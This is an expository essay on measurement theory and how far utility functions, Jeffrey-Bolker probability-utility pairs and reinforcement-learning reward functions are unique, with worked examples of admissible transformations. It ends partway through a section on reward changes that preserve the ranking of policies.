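# Which transformations of an objective preserve what an AI system values

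## What does it mean for two sets of numbers to carry the same information?

Measurement theory studies how numbers represent properties such as the weight of a stone or the warmth of a day. Philosophers, psychologists and mathematicians have developed it since the late nineteenth century, largely to settle arguments about what science can measure. Its basic observation is that some features of a measurement come from the thing being measured and others come from the choice of scale. For example, 10 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

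Values raise the same problem. Economists write a person's preferences as a utility function, engineers write a learning machine's goal as a reward function, and developers train chatbots with scores from a reward model. In each case, different numbers could represent the same preferences. It therefore helps to know whether two objectives differ in substance or only in notation before comparing them, adding them together, or training a system on one in place of the other.

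Numbers can have relations to one another that the things they describe do not. The number 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives this example and that of a survey in which people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are numerically equal, but they may not represent equal increases in conviction. We therefore have to find out which relations among the numbers represent relations among the things described, and then which changes to the numbers preserve those relations.

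### Weighing without numbers

The standard way to make this exact comes from *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963). It starts from a relational system, which is a set of things together with one or more relations on it. Examples are the people now living with the relation "was born before", stones with the relation "is no heavier than", and the real numbers with the relation "is at most". A system is numerical if the things in its set are numbers, and empirical if they are things such as stones, people or sounds.

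Measuring something means mapping an empirical system into a numerical one so that the relations are preserved. For stones, this means a function f such that stone a is no heavier than stone b exactly when f(a) ≤ f(b). Mathematicians call a structure-preserving map an isomorphism if it gives every object its own number, and a homomorphism if it can give two objects the same number, as it must when two stones weigh the same. Two systems can have the same structure even when their relations are different. For example, the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 under "at most" have the same structure as 20, 4, 1, −5 under "at least", when matched in the order listed.

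A representation theorem shows that any empirical system satisfying certain axioms has a structure-preserving map into a given numerical system. A uniqueness theorem shows how any two such maps can differ.

Mass is the cleanest case. An equal-arm balance gives an order, since the heavier pan drops, and it gives a way of combining objects, since two stones can share a pan. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, put the aim as two conditions: the numbers must follow the order on the balance, and the number for two objects in one pan must be the sum of their separate numbers. Suppes and Zinnes derive such numbers from six axioms. In words, and slightly loosely:

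- "No heavier than" is transitive.
- The grouping of objects within a pile makes no difference to its weight.
- Adding the same object to both pans preserves the comparison.
- If one object outweighs another, some third object exactly makes up the difference.
- Adding an object always makes a pile heavier.
- Enough copies of a lighter object will at least match a heavier one.

(Taken literally, these axioms require infinitely many objects, which no laboratory has. Suppes and Zinnes concede the point and say a finite version is possible.)

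To construct f, we pick any object e, say a brass weight, and give it the number 1. If three copies of a stone a are together no heavier than eight copies of the brass weight, then the stone's number can be at most 8/3. In general, whenever n copies of the stone are no heavier than m copies of the weight, the stone's number can be at most m/n. We define f(a) as the greatest lower bound of all such ratios m/n. Suppes and Zinnes state that this f preserves both the order and the sums, which is the representation theorem for mass.

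Suppose g is another assignment that preserves order and sums, and write k for g(e), the number g gives to the brass weight. Then g(a) = k·f(a) for every object a. If g(a) were smaller than k·f(a) for some stone a, some fraction m/n would lie between g(a)/k and f(a). Because m/n is below f(a), it is not one of the ceilings, so n copies of the stone outweigh m brass weights. Since g preserves order and sums, n·g(a) must exceed m·k, which puts g(a)/k above m/n and contradicts the choice of m/n. The case where g(a) is too large fails in a similar way. So any two measures of mass differ only by a positive factor, and mass is said to be "unique up to" multiplication by a positive number. Choosing between grams and pounds, for example, amounts to choosing e.

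The result depends on how the numbers represent the balance. If we replace each x with e^x, the combined pan corresponds to the product of two numbers instead of their sum. The new numbers represent the balance just as faithfully, but they are unique up to raising them all to the same positive power. Suppes and Zinnes therefore define a scale as the empirical system, the numerical system, and the map between them. A list of numbers has no scale type until somebody states which relations the numbers represent.

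### Scale types

The classification of scales is older than this formalism. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensation. After seven years of debate its members still disagreed, and one of them held that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, and that one can tell them apart by which transformations of a scale's values leave it able to do its job.

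Stevens named four kinds of scale: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. A nominal scale uses numbers as labels, like those on football shirts, and matters little for objectives. Suppes and Zinnes defined these types exactly and also covered difference and absolute scales. An admissible transformation, in their terms, is a change of numbers that is allowed for a given scale. In the table, x is the old number and x′ is the new one.

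| Scale type | Admissible transformations | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function of x | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | order, ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Difference | x′ = x + b | order, differences | logarithm of mass |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | order, ratios | mass |
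| Absolute | x′ = x only | everything | number of people in a room |

An interval scale allows positive affine transformations, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The logarithm of mass is an example of the less familiar difference scale. Changing the unit of mass multiplies every mass by some factor a, which adds the constant log a to every logarithm, because log(ax) = log a + log x. The choice of unit for mass therefore becomes a choice of zero point for its logarithm, and the differences between logarithms do not change. Suppes and Zinnes take their example of a difference scale from Thurstone's model of paired comparisons, which is related to the models that developers now fit to human judgments of chatbot answers.

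The smaller the class of admissible transformations, the more information the numbers carry. Authors do not always agree on how to classify a quantity. Stevens put counting among the ratio scales, but Suppes and Zinnes treated it as absolute because the unit is fixed when counting people. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, object that Stevens did not explain why these classes should matter and not others, and they report a later theorem that partly answers the objection. It shows that, for measurement onto the real numbers, only three scale types combine a rich set of symmetries with a reasonably definite assignment of numbers: ratio, interval, and one type between them. They also fault Stevens for trusting intuition about which procedures yield a ratio scale. A claim that a score is an interval scale has to follow from an explicit model of how the score arises.

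Data can easily be too weak to determine an interval scale. Suppose we know only the order of four objects and which of any two gaps between them is larger. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and the numbers 1, 2, 5, 15 could represent the same facts, but the last gap is four times the first in one list and ten times the first in the other, so no positive affine transformation turns one list into the other. Suppes and Zinnes call such scales hyperordinal and note that some methods of measuring utility yield nothing stronger. With twenty or more objects and no gap wildly out of proportion, the numbers can vary less and the scale comes close to an interval scale.

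Even for temperature, people have to choose which relation the numbers represent. Thermometric fluids expand at different rates that are not linearly related, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. Whether or not Mach was right about temperature, the relation that any scale represents has to be specified before the question of uniqueness has an answer.

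### Which sentences survive a change of scale

The type of a scale determines which claims about its numbers are meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. A meaningful statement can be false. For example, "This pebble weighs more than the Moon" is meaningful because it is false in every unit.

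If yesterday was 15 degrees Celsius and today is 30, the sentence "today is twice as warm as yesterday" looks true. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 59 and 86, and 86 is about 1.46 times 59. Because the sentence is true in one admissible notation and false in another, it is meaningless on an interval scale. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, which is not an arbitrary choice, so it is a ratio scale. On that scale the sentence is meaningful but false, because today is about 5 per cent warmer.

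The statement "This stone is twice as heavy as that one" stays true whatever unit of mass we use. If the masses are 4 and 2 kilograms, changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor a, and 4a is still twice 2a.

"The first rise in temperature was twice as large as the second" also passes, even on an interval scale. Suppose the temperatures on three days are 10, 20 and 25 degrees Celsius, so the rises are 10 and 5. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 50, 68 and 77, and the rises are 18 and 9. Subtracting one temperature from another cancels the constant b, and dividing one rise by the other cancels the factor a.

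Suppes and Zinnes show that whether a statement about interval-scale measurements is meaningful depends on the whole statement, not just on whether it uses addition. "The temperatures of two days add up to more than the temperature of a third" is meaningless. With temperatures of 1, 2 and 2 it is true, but after lowering every reading by 1 it is false, since 0 + 1 does not exceed 1. "January was warmer on average than February" also involves addition, but it is meaningful because a shift changes both averages by the same amount. Suppes and Zinnes also consider the claim that two different quantities, like a person's height and weight, add up to a constant. Whether this claim is meaningful depends on the scales, not on the physical nature of height and weight. On ratio scales it is meaningless, because a change of units can alter the two quantities in different proportions. It would be meaningful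 if both quantities were on difference scales, since the constant could be adjusted to offset both shifts.

The sharpest dispute in this tradition is about statistics. Stevens held that scale type limits which statistics are proper, so that an ordinal scale allows medians but, strictly speaking, not means. The worry is real, because two minerals at 1 and 5 on a hardness scale average more than two at 2 and 3, yet if the 5 becomes 3.5, which alters no ranking, they average less. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collect the case against the rule. They cite Frederic Lord's story of a professor accused of selling unusually low football numbers to the freshmen, in which averaging the numbers settles the accusation even though they are only labels. They also cite John Tukey's point that a slightly miscalibrated interval scale would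 drop to ordinal and lose most of its information. Their own view is that scale type depends on the question. For example, a raffle ticket numbered 126 identifies a winner, but it also gives some idea of how many people came. Stevens himself granted that the means his rule forbids often lead to fruitful results. The critics seem right that nobody can read a scale type off the data and that scale type doesn't restrict what anyone may calculate. But this doesn't justify a conclusion that reverses under an arbitrary relabelling. Lord's story arguably fits the definition of meaningfulness, since the complaint was about the numerals printed on the shirts, and for that complaint no relabelling is admissible.

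### Three kinds of objective

Researchers have recently applied this tradition to AI systems. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a general theory in which a leaderboard is an ordinal scale and energy use is a ratio scale. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines safety tests similarly. Both papers are about measuring AI systems, but the same questions apply to numbers that express the goals of a person or a system. These numbers come in three main forms.

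A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get larger numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual requirement is that the preferred option also has the larger expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

A reward function R assigns a number to each step of a process. At each step, the process is in some state s, such as a position on a chessboard. The agent takes an action a, and the process moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend on s and a. The reward for that step is R(s, a, s′).

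A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To judge a policy one needs the return, which adds up the rewards along a whole course of events:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here γ is the discount rate, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return.

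A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually fit it to human judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, using a statistical model, such as Bradley and Terry's, that links scores to choices. They then train a language model to give responses that score well.

For a utility function, the empirical system is a set of options with a preference relation, which is close to the stones on the balance. For a reward model, the judgments only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward function is further from the classical pattern because its numbers attach to single steps, while the relation of interest, the policy ordering, ranks whole policies.

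The textbook definition of an admissible transformation does not fit rewards well. Suppes and Zinnes define it as a function from old numbers to new ones, so objects with equal numbers still have equal numbers afterwards. Potential shaping, however, adds to each step's reward an amount that depends on the states before and after the step. This can make two equal rewards unequal without changing the ordering of policies. The natural remedy is to count any change as admissible if the numbers still represent the same relations afterwards, even if equal numbers become unequal. All the functions that represent the same relations then form a uniqueness class, and two objectives carry the same information about those relations when they belong to the same class.

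## How unique is a utility function?

How unique a utility function is depends on which preferences it has to represent. Someone planning an evening might prefer a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Applying any strictly increasing function to the numbers keeps the outcomes in the same order, so preferences over sure outcomes yield only an ordinal scale. They don't determine whether the film is nearly as good as the concert or barely better than staying at home.

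The ordinalists, a school of economists, argued that we should therefore stop treating utility as a numerical magnitude. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this threatened the idea of maximising expected utility, because a quantity that does not exist cannot be averaged. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of their utilities. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

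### From gambles to an interval scale

A lottery, in this theory, assigns a probability to each outcome. Lotteries can be mixed: with probability p you get lottery A, and otherwise you get lottery B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory places three conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries, which d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, state in a slightly more technical form:

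- **Ordering.** The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with any third lottery C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C.

Continuity rules out values that take absolute priority over others. Someone who would refuse even the tiniest risk of death for a better evening violates it. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this axiom is central to the dispute about justice between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, and that Rawls's defenders would do best to reject it. But Daskal doubts that such absolute priorities are common. People who take a painkiller for a headache accept a very small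 risk to things they value far more. Independence, the axiom that a component shared by two lotteries should not affect the choice between them, has attracted more criticism than continuity.

If the three conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the person is not indifferent between all of them. To construct u, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Continuity implies that any other outcome x is exactly as good as a gamble with some probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. We set u(x) to this p, which is unique because independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always an improvement.

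Now take any lottery, with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …. By independence, we can replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse. What remains is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes alone, and its chance of the best outcome is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. The person always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so they rank lotteries by expected utility.

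The same construction proves uniqueness. Suppose v is another function whose expected value ranks lotteries correctly. The outcome x is exactly as good as its equivalent gamble, so v must give them the same value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(best) + (1 − u(x))·v(worst)

Rearranging gives

v(x) = [v(best) − v(worst)]·u(x) + v(worst)

This has the form au + b, with a greater than zero because the best outcome is preferred to the worst. Conversely, replacing u with au + b changes every expected utility from E to aE + b, which preserves the ranking. Utility is therefore an interval scale. Choosing v(worst) and v(best) determines every other value, just as choosing the numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water determines every other temperature reading.

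Suppose staying at home has utility 0, the film 0.6 and the concert 1. The 0.6 means the person is indifferent between the film and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the concert and a 40 per cent chance of staying at home. An even gamble between the concert and home has expected utility 0.5, so the person prefers the film. If we multiply the utilities by 10 and add 5, they become 5, 11 and 15. The even gamble now has expected utility 10 and the film has 11, so the person still prefers the film.

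Cubing the utilities gives 0, 0.216 and 1. The outcomes stay in the same order, but the even gamble still scores 0.5 while the film now scores 0.216. An agent that maximised the expected value of the cubed numbers would take the gamble. A transformation can therefore preserve every choice between certain outcomes and still reverse choices under risk.

Economists summarise a person's attitude to financial risk with the Arrow-Pratt measure, −u″/u′, where u is the utility of money and u′ and u″ are its first and second derivatives. Replacing u with au + b multiplies both derivatives by a, so the measure does not change. D'Aspremont and Mongin note that a non-affine transformation does change it, but anyone who knows the transformation can undo it and compute the original value.

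### Is the interval scale a fact about the agent?

The uniqueness proof assumed that the number for a lottery is the average of the numbers for its outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that the preferences do not require this, and another economist, John Weymark, later made the objection precise. They were criticizing Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which rested on his proof that, under certain conditions, overall good is a sum of individuals' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Sen replied that "welfare" need not refer to those numbers.

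If a representation only has to give larger numbers to preferred lotteries, any increasing function of expected utility will do. Suppose we cube the expected utilities. The film then scores 0.216 and the even gamble scores 0.5 cubed, or 0.125, so the film still ranks higher. The outcomes have the numbers 0, 0.216 and 1, the same list that led to the wrong choice above. They work here because we now score a gamble by taking the cube root of each outcome's number, averaging the roots, and cubing the result.

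The two lists lead to the same choice in every case, but the first puts the film 60 per cent of the way from home to concert and the second puts it about 22 per cent of the way. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, every numerical representation of preferences that satisfy the axioms either averages in the ordinary way or is an increasing function of one that does. The philosopher Hilary Greaves accordingly includes a condition when she states the uniqueness theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), writing that utility is unique up to positive affine transformation "given the requirement of expectational representation".

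The same thing happened with mass, where replacing x with e^x turned sums into products. That substitution works for utility too. If w = e^u, we can rank lotteries by the product of the outcomes' w-values, each raised to the power of its probability:

w(x₁)^p₁ · w(x₂)^p₂ · …

If each utility u is replaced by w = e^u, lotteries can be ranked by multiplying the w-values of their outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability. This product equals e raised to the expected utility, so it puts lotteries in the same order. Changing u to au + b, with a > 0, changes w to e^b·w^a, so the w-values are unique up to raising to a positive power and multiplication by a positive number. The same preferences therefore give an interval scale under the expected-utility rule and a different type of scale under the product rule.

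The philosopher Edward Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, uses length to show what such a change involves. Ordinary lengths add when we lay two rods end to end, but we could use numbers that multiply instead. Hooke's law says that the force on a spring is a constant k times the distance it has stretched. For an unstretched spring that distance is 0, which becomes 1 on the multiplicative scale, so the usual formula gives a force of k when there should be none. The error comes from using the new numbers in the old law, and if we rewrite the law to suit them, it makes all the same predictions as before. Likewise, cubed utilities give wrong results only when somebody averages them in the ordinary way.

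The bare mathematical point does not count against utility in particular, because if it showed that utility is not really an interval scale, it would equally show that mass is not really a ratio scale. Sen's objection has more force because it seems that the utilities ought also to match how good each outcome is for the person. Someone may choose the film over the even gamble because the film is almost as enjoyable as the concert. Someone else may find the film much less enjoyable but dislike taking chances. If both are indifferent between the film and a 60 per cent chance of the concert, the film gets a utility of 0.6 for both. *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that these utilities are cardinal (they carry information about the sizes of differences) only because they are linear in the probabilities of the lotteries, and in no other context.

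### Can mixing settle the matter?

The philosopher John Broome replied that Sen and Weymark had overlooked part of the structure of preferences. According to the abstract of an earlier version of Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Broome argued that the theory contains an operation as well as a ranking. People rank lotteries, but lotteries can also be combined into mixtures, and on his view this makes the theory cardinal. The reply is attractive because measuring the weight of stones works in a similar way. Ordering stones from light to heavy gives only an ordinal scale, but we get a ratio scale once we can also put two stones in one pan of a balance.

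In the published *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse, who defended Harsanyi in *Harsanyi's 'Utilitarian Theorem' and Utilitarianism* (Risse, 2002), point to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he denies that this feature gives a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal. The blunter conclusion in the earlier abstract is that the original criticism extends to the fuller description that includes mixing.

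The mass example shows how the criticism can still hold. Once we include mixing, we must represent it by some numerical operation. This could be the ordinary average, the weighted product above, or the rule that averages cube roots, since each respects both the ranking and the mixing. Including an operation among the facts narrows down the numbers only after we choose which numerical operation represents it. For stones, we choose addition because it is simple and the rest of physics uses it. Neither reason shows that equal differences in utility are equal differences in how good a life is.

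Weymark found that another of Broome's proposals relies on a strength-of-preference relation in addition to the axioms of expected utility. Such a relation would compare differences directly. For instance, a person might judge that moving from home to the film is a bigger improvement than moving from the film to the concert. With a rich enough set of outcomes, an ordering of such differences can fix an interval scale without any gambles. This would be additional evidence, but it would leave open Sen's question of whether the scale obtained from differences matches the one obtained from gambles.

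### Does "well-being" already have a scale?

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by questioning Sen's assumption that the word "well-being" already refers to a quantity with definite differences. Greaves suspects that it did not, at least before decision theory, and compares it to the word "big" as applied to cubic packages. Everyone knows which of two cubes is bigger, but in ordinary usage "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide depends on which of these is meant.

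When existing usage doesn't determine what a scientific term means, people usually pick a meaning. After Einstein, "mass" could mean either an object's rest mass or a quantity that grows with its speed, and Newton's usage didn't determine which. Textbook writers stipulated one. According to Greaves, Harsanyi likewise stipulated a meaning for "well-being". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested that utility might have a history similar to that of temperature, which was originally defined only up to any increasing transformation, until thermometry narrowed the allowed transformations to linear ones.

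Greaves thinks Harsanyi and Sen talked past each other because they had different ideas about what gives a word content. Harsanyi wrote as though a quantity needs a measurement procedure, and gambles supply one. Sen was content to say that his welfare numbers reflected introspection. Greaves rejects both standards. Requiring a separate measurement procedure for every term would exclude even "force" and "mass" in Newtonian mechanics, since we need each to measure the other. Introspection is not enough either, because feeling that we understand a question doesn't guarantee that it has content.

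The case for indeterminacy would be weaker if there were a good rival scale, and Greaves considers three candidates. If well-being is happiness, we might count the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness. Or neuroscientists might discover that happiness depends on some physical quantity, such as the firing rate of a type of neuron, and we could use that quantity's scale. A third method would divide the goodness of a life into separate contributions from health, housing, education and so on, and require the contributions to add up. The first two assume hedonism, and the third assumes that the value of each good does not depend on the others, which is implausible in this case. Greaves also argues that there is some reason to think a scale derived from gambles measures what matters, since it comes from judgements about how much it is worth risking for an improvement, whereas a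 count of brain states might have little to do with importance.

These arguments make it hard to accuse Harsanyi of overlooking a well-defined quantity, but they do not show that the preferences determine the interval scale. On Greaves's own account, the scale rests on a stipulation, and somebody who found a better measure of happiness could stipulate differently. The probability at which a person is indifferent does not depend on any stipulation. Every adequate representation, whatever its rule for scoring gambles, has to give the film the same number as a 60 per cent chance of the concert. If engineers build an artificial agent to maximise an expected value, the averaging rule is part of the design, so the admissible transformations are the positive affine ones. This does not settle whether the agent's numbers also measure how good things are.

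### When probabilities are unknown too

So far we have taken the probabilities as given. In practice we often have to infer what somebody believes and what they want from the same choices, whether we are studying a person or a language model. The statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which preferences determine a unique probability function and an interval-scale utility function. His theory divides the world into states, such as rain and no rain, and assumes that people can rank every assignment of outcomes to states.

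Even here, whether the probabilities are unique depends on the form of the theory. Elliott points out that we can replace them with almost any others if we let the utility of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. Suppose a person thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. We can instead describe the person as giving rain a probability of 0.8 if we multiply all utilities in rain by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and all utilities in dry weather by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so the person's choices do too. A constructivist, for whom probabilities are only a way of describing preferences, sees no difference between the two descriptions. A realist thinks beliefs are psychological states that help cause preferences, and can hold that at most one of the descriptions is right. Elliott takes the realist side in this case, but accepts that other changes,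 such as writing probabilities multiplicatively and adjusting the decision rule to match, are only changes of notation.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which probability and utility are entangled even without such state-dependent utilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a clear account of it. Savage's theory asks people to rank gambles that could not exist, such as one in which tomorrow's weather will be fine if this coin lands heads. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, people rank propositions about the actual world, such as "I go for a swim with friends", and each proposition keeps whatever probability the person gives it. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

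U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The theory assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so it has no final outcomes. For example, a swim may or may not involve a cramp, and a cramp may or may not lead to drowning. Under its main axiom, "A or B" ranks between A and B when they cannot both be true. This is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because it does not let us choose the proportions in which things are mixed.

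Another axiom lets us infer probabilities from preferences. Suppose that A and B are equally good, and that a third proposition C is better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because C has the same weight in both averages. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every suitable C. Broome admits that this explanation presupposes the averaging rule that the axioms are supposed to establish, but notes that one of Savage's axioms has the same defect.

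These preferences are enough to guarantee that suitable probabilities and utilities exist, but they leave more freedom than before. Bolker's uniqueness theorem says that a second pair, P′ and U′, represents the same preferences exactly when

U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d) and P′ = P(cU + d)

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0
- cU(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A
- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true

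The condition on T makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the condition on every A keeps them positive. To see why the order of preference survives, we can subtract the new utility of B from that of A:

U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc)[U(A) − U(B)] / [(cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)]

Every factor on the right other than U(A) − U(B) is positive, so the two differences have the same sign. The averaging rule also still holds, because P′ and the product P′U′ both still add up across mutually exclusive propositions. The new freedom comes from c, because when c is 0, d must be 1, and the transformation is an ordinary positive affine one that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

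Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, a good one with utility 1 or a bad one with utility −1, each with probability 0.5. T is the proposition that one or the other happens, so its utility is 0. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The probability of the good event becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its utility becomes 1/1.5 = 2/3. The probability of the bad event becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its utility becomes −1/0.5 = −2. The utility of T is still 0, because 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.

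The same preferences could therefore belong to someone who thinks the events equally likely and cares equally about each, or to an optimist who expects the good event but cares much more about the bad one. The utilities do not even form an interval scale, because the good and bad events are equally far from T in the first description, while the bad event is three times as far away in the second. If no proposition in the example has a utility outside the range from −1 to 1, then c can be any number strictly between −1 and 1. The preferences are then compatible with any probability of the good event, 0.5(1 + c), strictly between 0 and 1.

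Broome sets the utility of T to 0, which forces b = 0 and d = 1. The product of probability and utility then changes only from PU to aPU, so it behaves like a ratio scale. In the example, a is 1, and the products are 0.5 and −0.5 in both descriptions. The preferences determine how much each event contributes to the total, up to a choice of unit, but not how much of that contribution comes from belief and how much from desire.

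The transformation can also create or remove correlations. Suppose a person is unsure whether they will take an umbrella tomorrow and thinks this is independent of whether it will rain. The table shows the result of applying the same values of a, b, c and d to the four possibilities.

| Possibility | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Umbrella, dry | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
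| No umbrella, rain | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.0625 | −6 |
| No umbrella, dry | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

In the original description, the chance of rain is 50 per cent whether or not the person takes the umbrella. In the new one, it is about 44 per cent if they take it and 14 per cent if they leave it at home, as though leaving it were a sign of good weather. But getting wet is now so much worse that the person still prefers to take the umbrella. The utility of taking it changes from 0.25 to about 0.22, and the utility of leaving it changes from −0.25 to about −0.29.

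A picture makes the freedom less mysterious. Draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its utility as the vertical one. The utility of a proposition is then the slope of its arrow, and joining two propositions that exclude each other means adding their arrows. We can rotate, stretch or slant the whole picture without disturbing these additions. As long as we don't reflect it, and every arrow still points to the right, the slopes keep their order. Some writers therefore call the change a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. (Strictly speaking, the umbrella example slants the picture, moving the tip of each arrow sideways by half its height.)

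### What makes the probabilities unique again

If a proposition A is exactly as good as the status quo T, then cU(A) + d equals cU(T) + d, which is 1, so P′(A) = P(A). For example, if a person doesn't care how a coin lands, and the result tells them nothing about anything they do care about, their preferences can fix its probability of landing heads. Only the probabilities of propositions better or worse than the status quo can change, and unfortunately those are the propositions for which we most want to separate belief from desire.

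The probabilities become unique if utility is unbounded both above and below. The quantity cU(A) + d must be positive for every A. If c were positive, a proposition with low enough utility would make the quantity negative, and if c were negative, one with high enough utility would. So c must be 0, the probabilities cannot change, and utility is again an interval scale.

It is not enough for utility to be unbounded in one direction. Suppose that utilities have no upper limit but never fall below −1, and that T has utility 0. With the same numbers as before, the new utility is U/(0.5U + 1), which approaches 2 as U grows but never reaches it. The new utilities therefore have an upper limit, although the preferences haven't changed. So in this theory, the claim that somebody's utilities have no upper limit can fail the test of meaningfulness, and Broome warns against taking unboundedness to mean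 extreme desirability.

Decision theories other than the Jeffrey-Bolker theory usually forbid unbounded utilities. If we can assign probabilities to prizes as we like, we can build a gamble that offers utility 2 with probability 1/2, utility 4 with probability 1/4, utility 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory avoids this problem because it does not let us choose the probabilities freely. However, it is hard to tell whether anyone's preferences are unbounded in the required sense. Having no best and no worst proposition is necessary but not sufficient, and Broome finds Jeffrey's exact condition "intuitively opaque".

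A more practical remedy is to collect more information. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explain why other theories determine probabilities more precisely: those theories start from a wider range of preferences, including preferences over artificial gambles. We can also ask about beliefs directly. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott combines a preference relation with a second relation that records which of two events a person is more confident in. Under suitable conditions, the two relations together determine a unique probability function, even when the person has only finitely many things to compare.

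## Which changes to a reward function leave the ranking of policies unchanged?

Because rewards attach to single steps while the policy ordering ranks whole policies, many different reward functions can produce the same ordering.

We hold the environment fixed, meaning the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the probabilities of starting in each state, and the discount rate. (Reward functions that give the same ranking of policies in one environment can give different rankings in another, which is a separate problem.) An environment together with a reward function is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

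The running example is an agent with discount rate γ = 0.9 that chooses between two paths. The short path takes one step, with a reward of 5. The long path takes three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 6. The episode ends after either path. The short path has a return of 5 and the long path has a return of 0.9² × 6 = 4.86, so the short path is slightly better.

### Three changes that preserve the ranking

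**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward, and therefore every policy's expected return, by the same positive number. If we double the rewards at the fork, the returns become 10 and 9.72.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines **successor redistribution** as any change to the reward function that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state. It matters when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2, and the agent gets 10 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B. The expected reward is 8, and if we change the two rewards to 5 and 20, it is still 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. A policy controls how often the agent takes the action but not which state follows, so no policy's expected return changes. A transition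 that can never happen has no effect on these expectations, so its reward can be anything.

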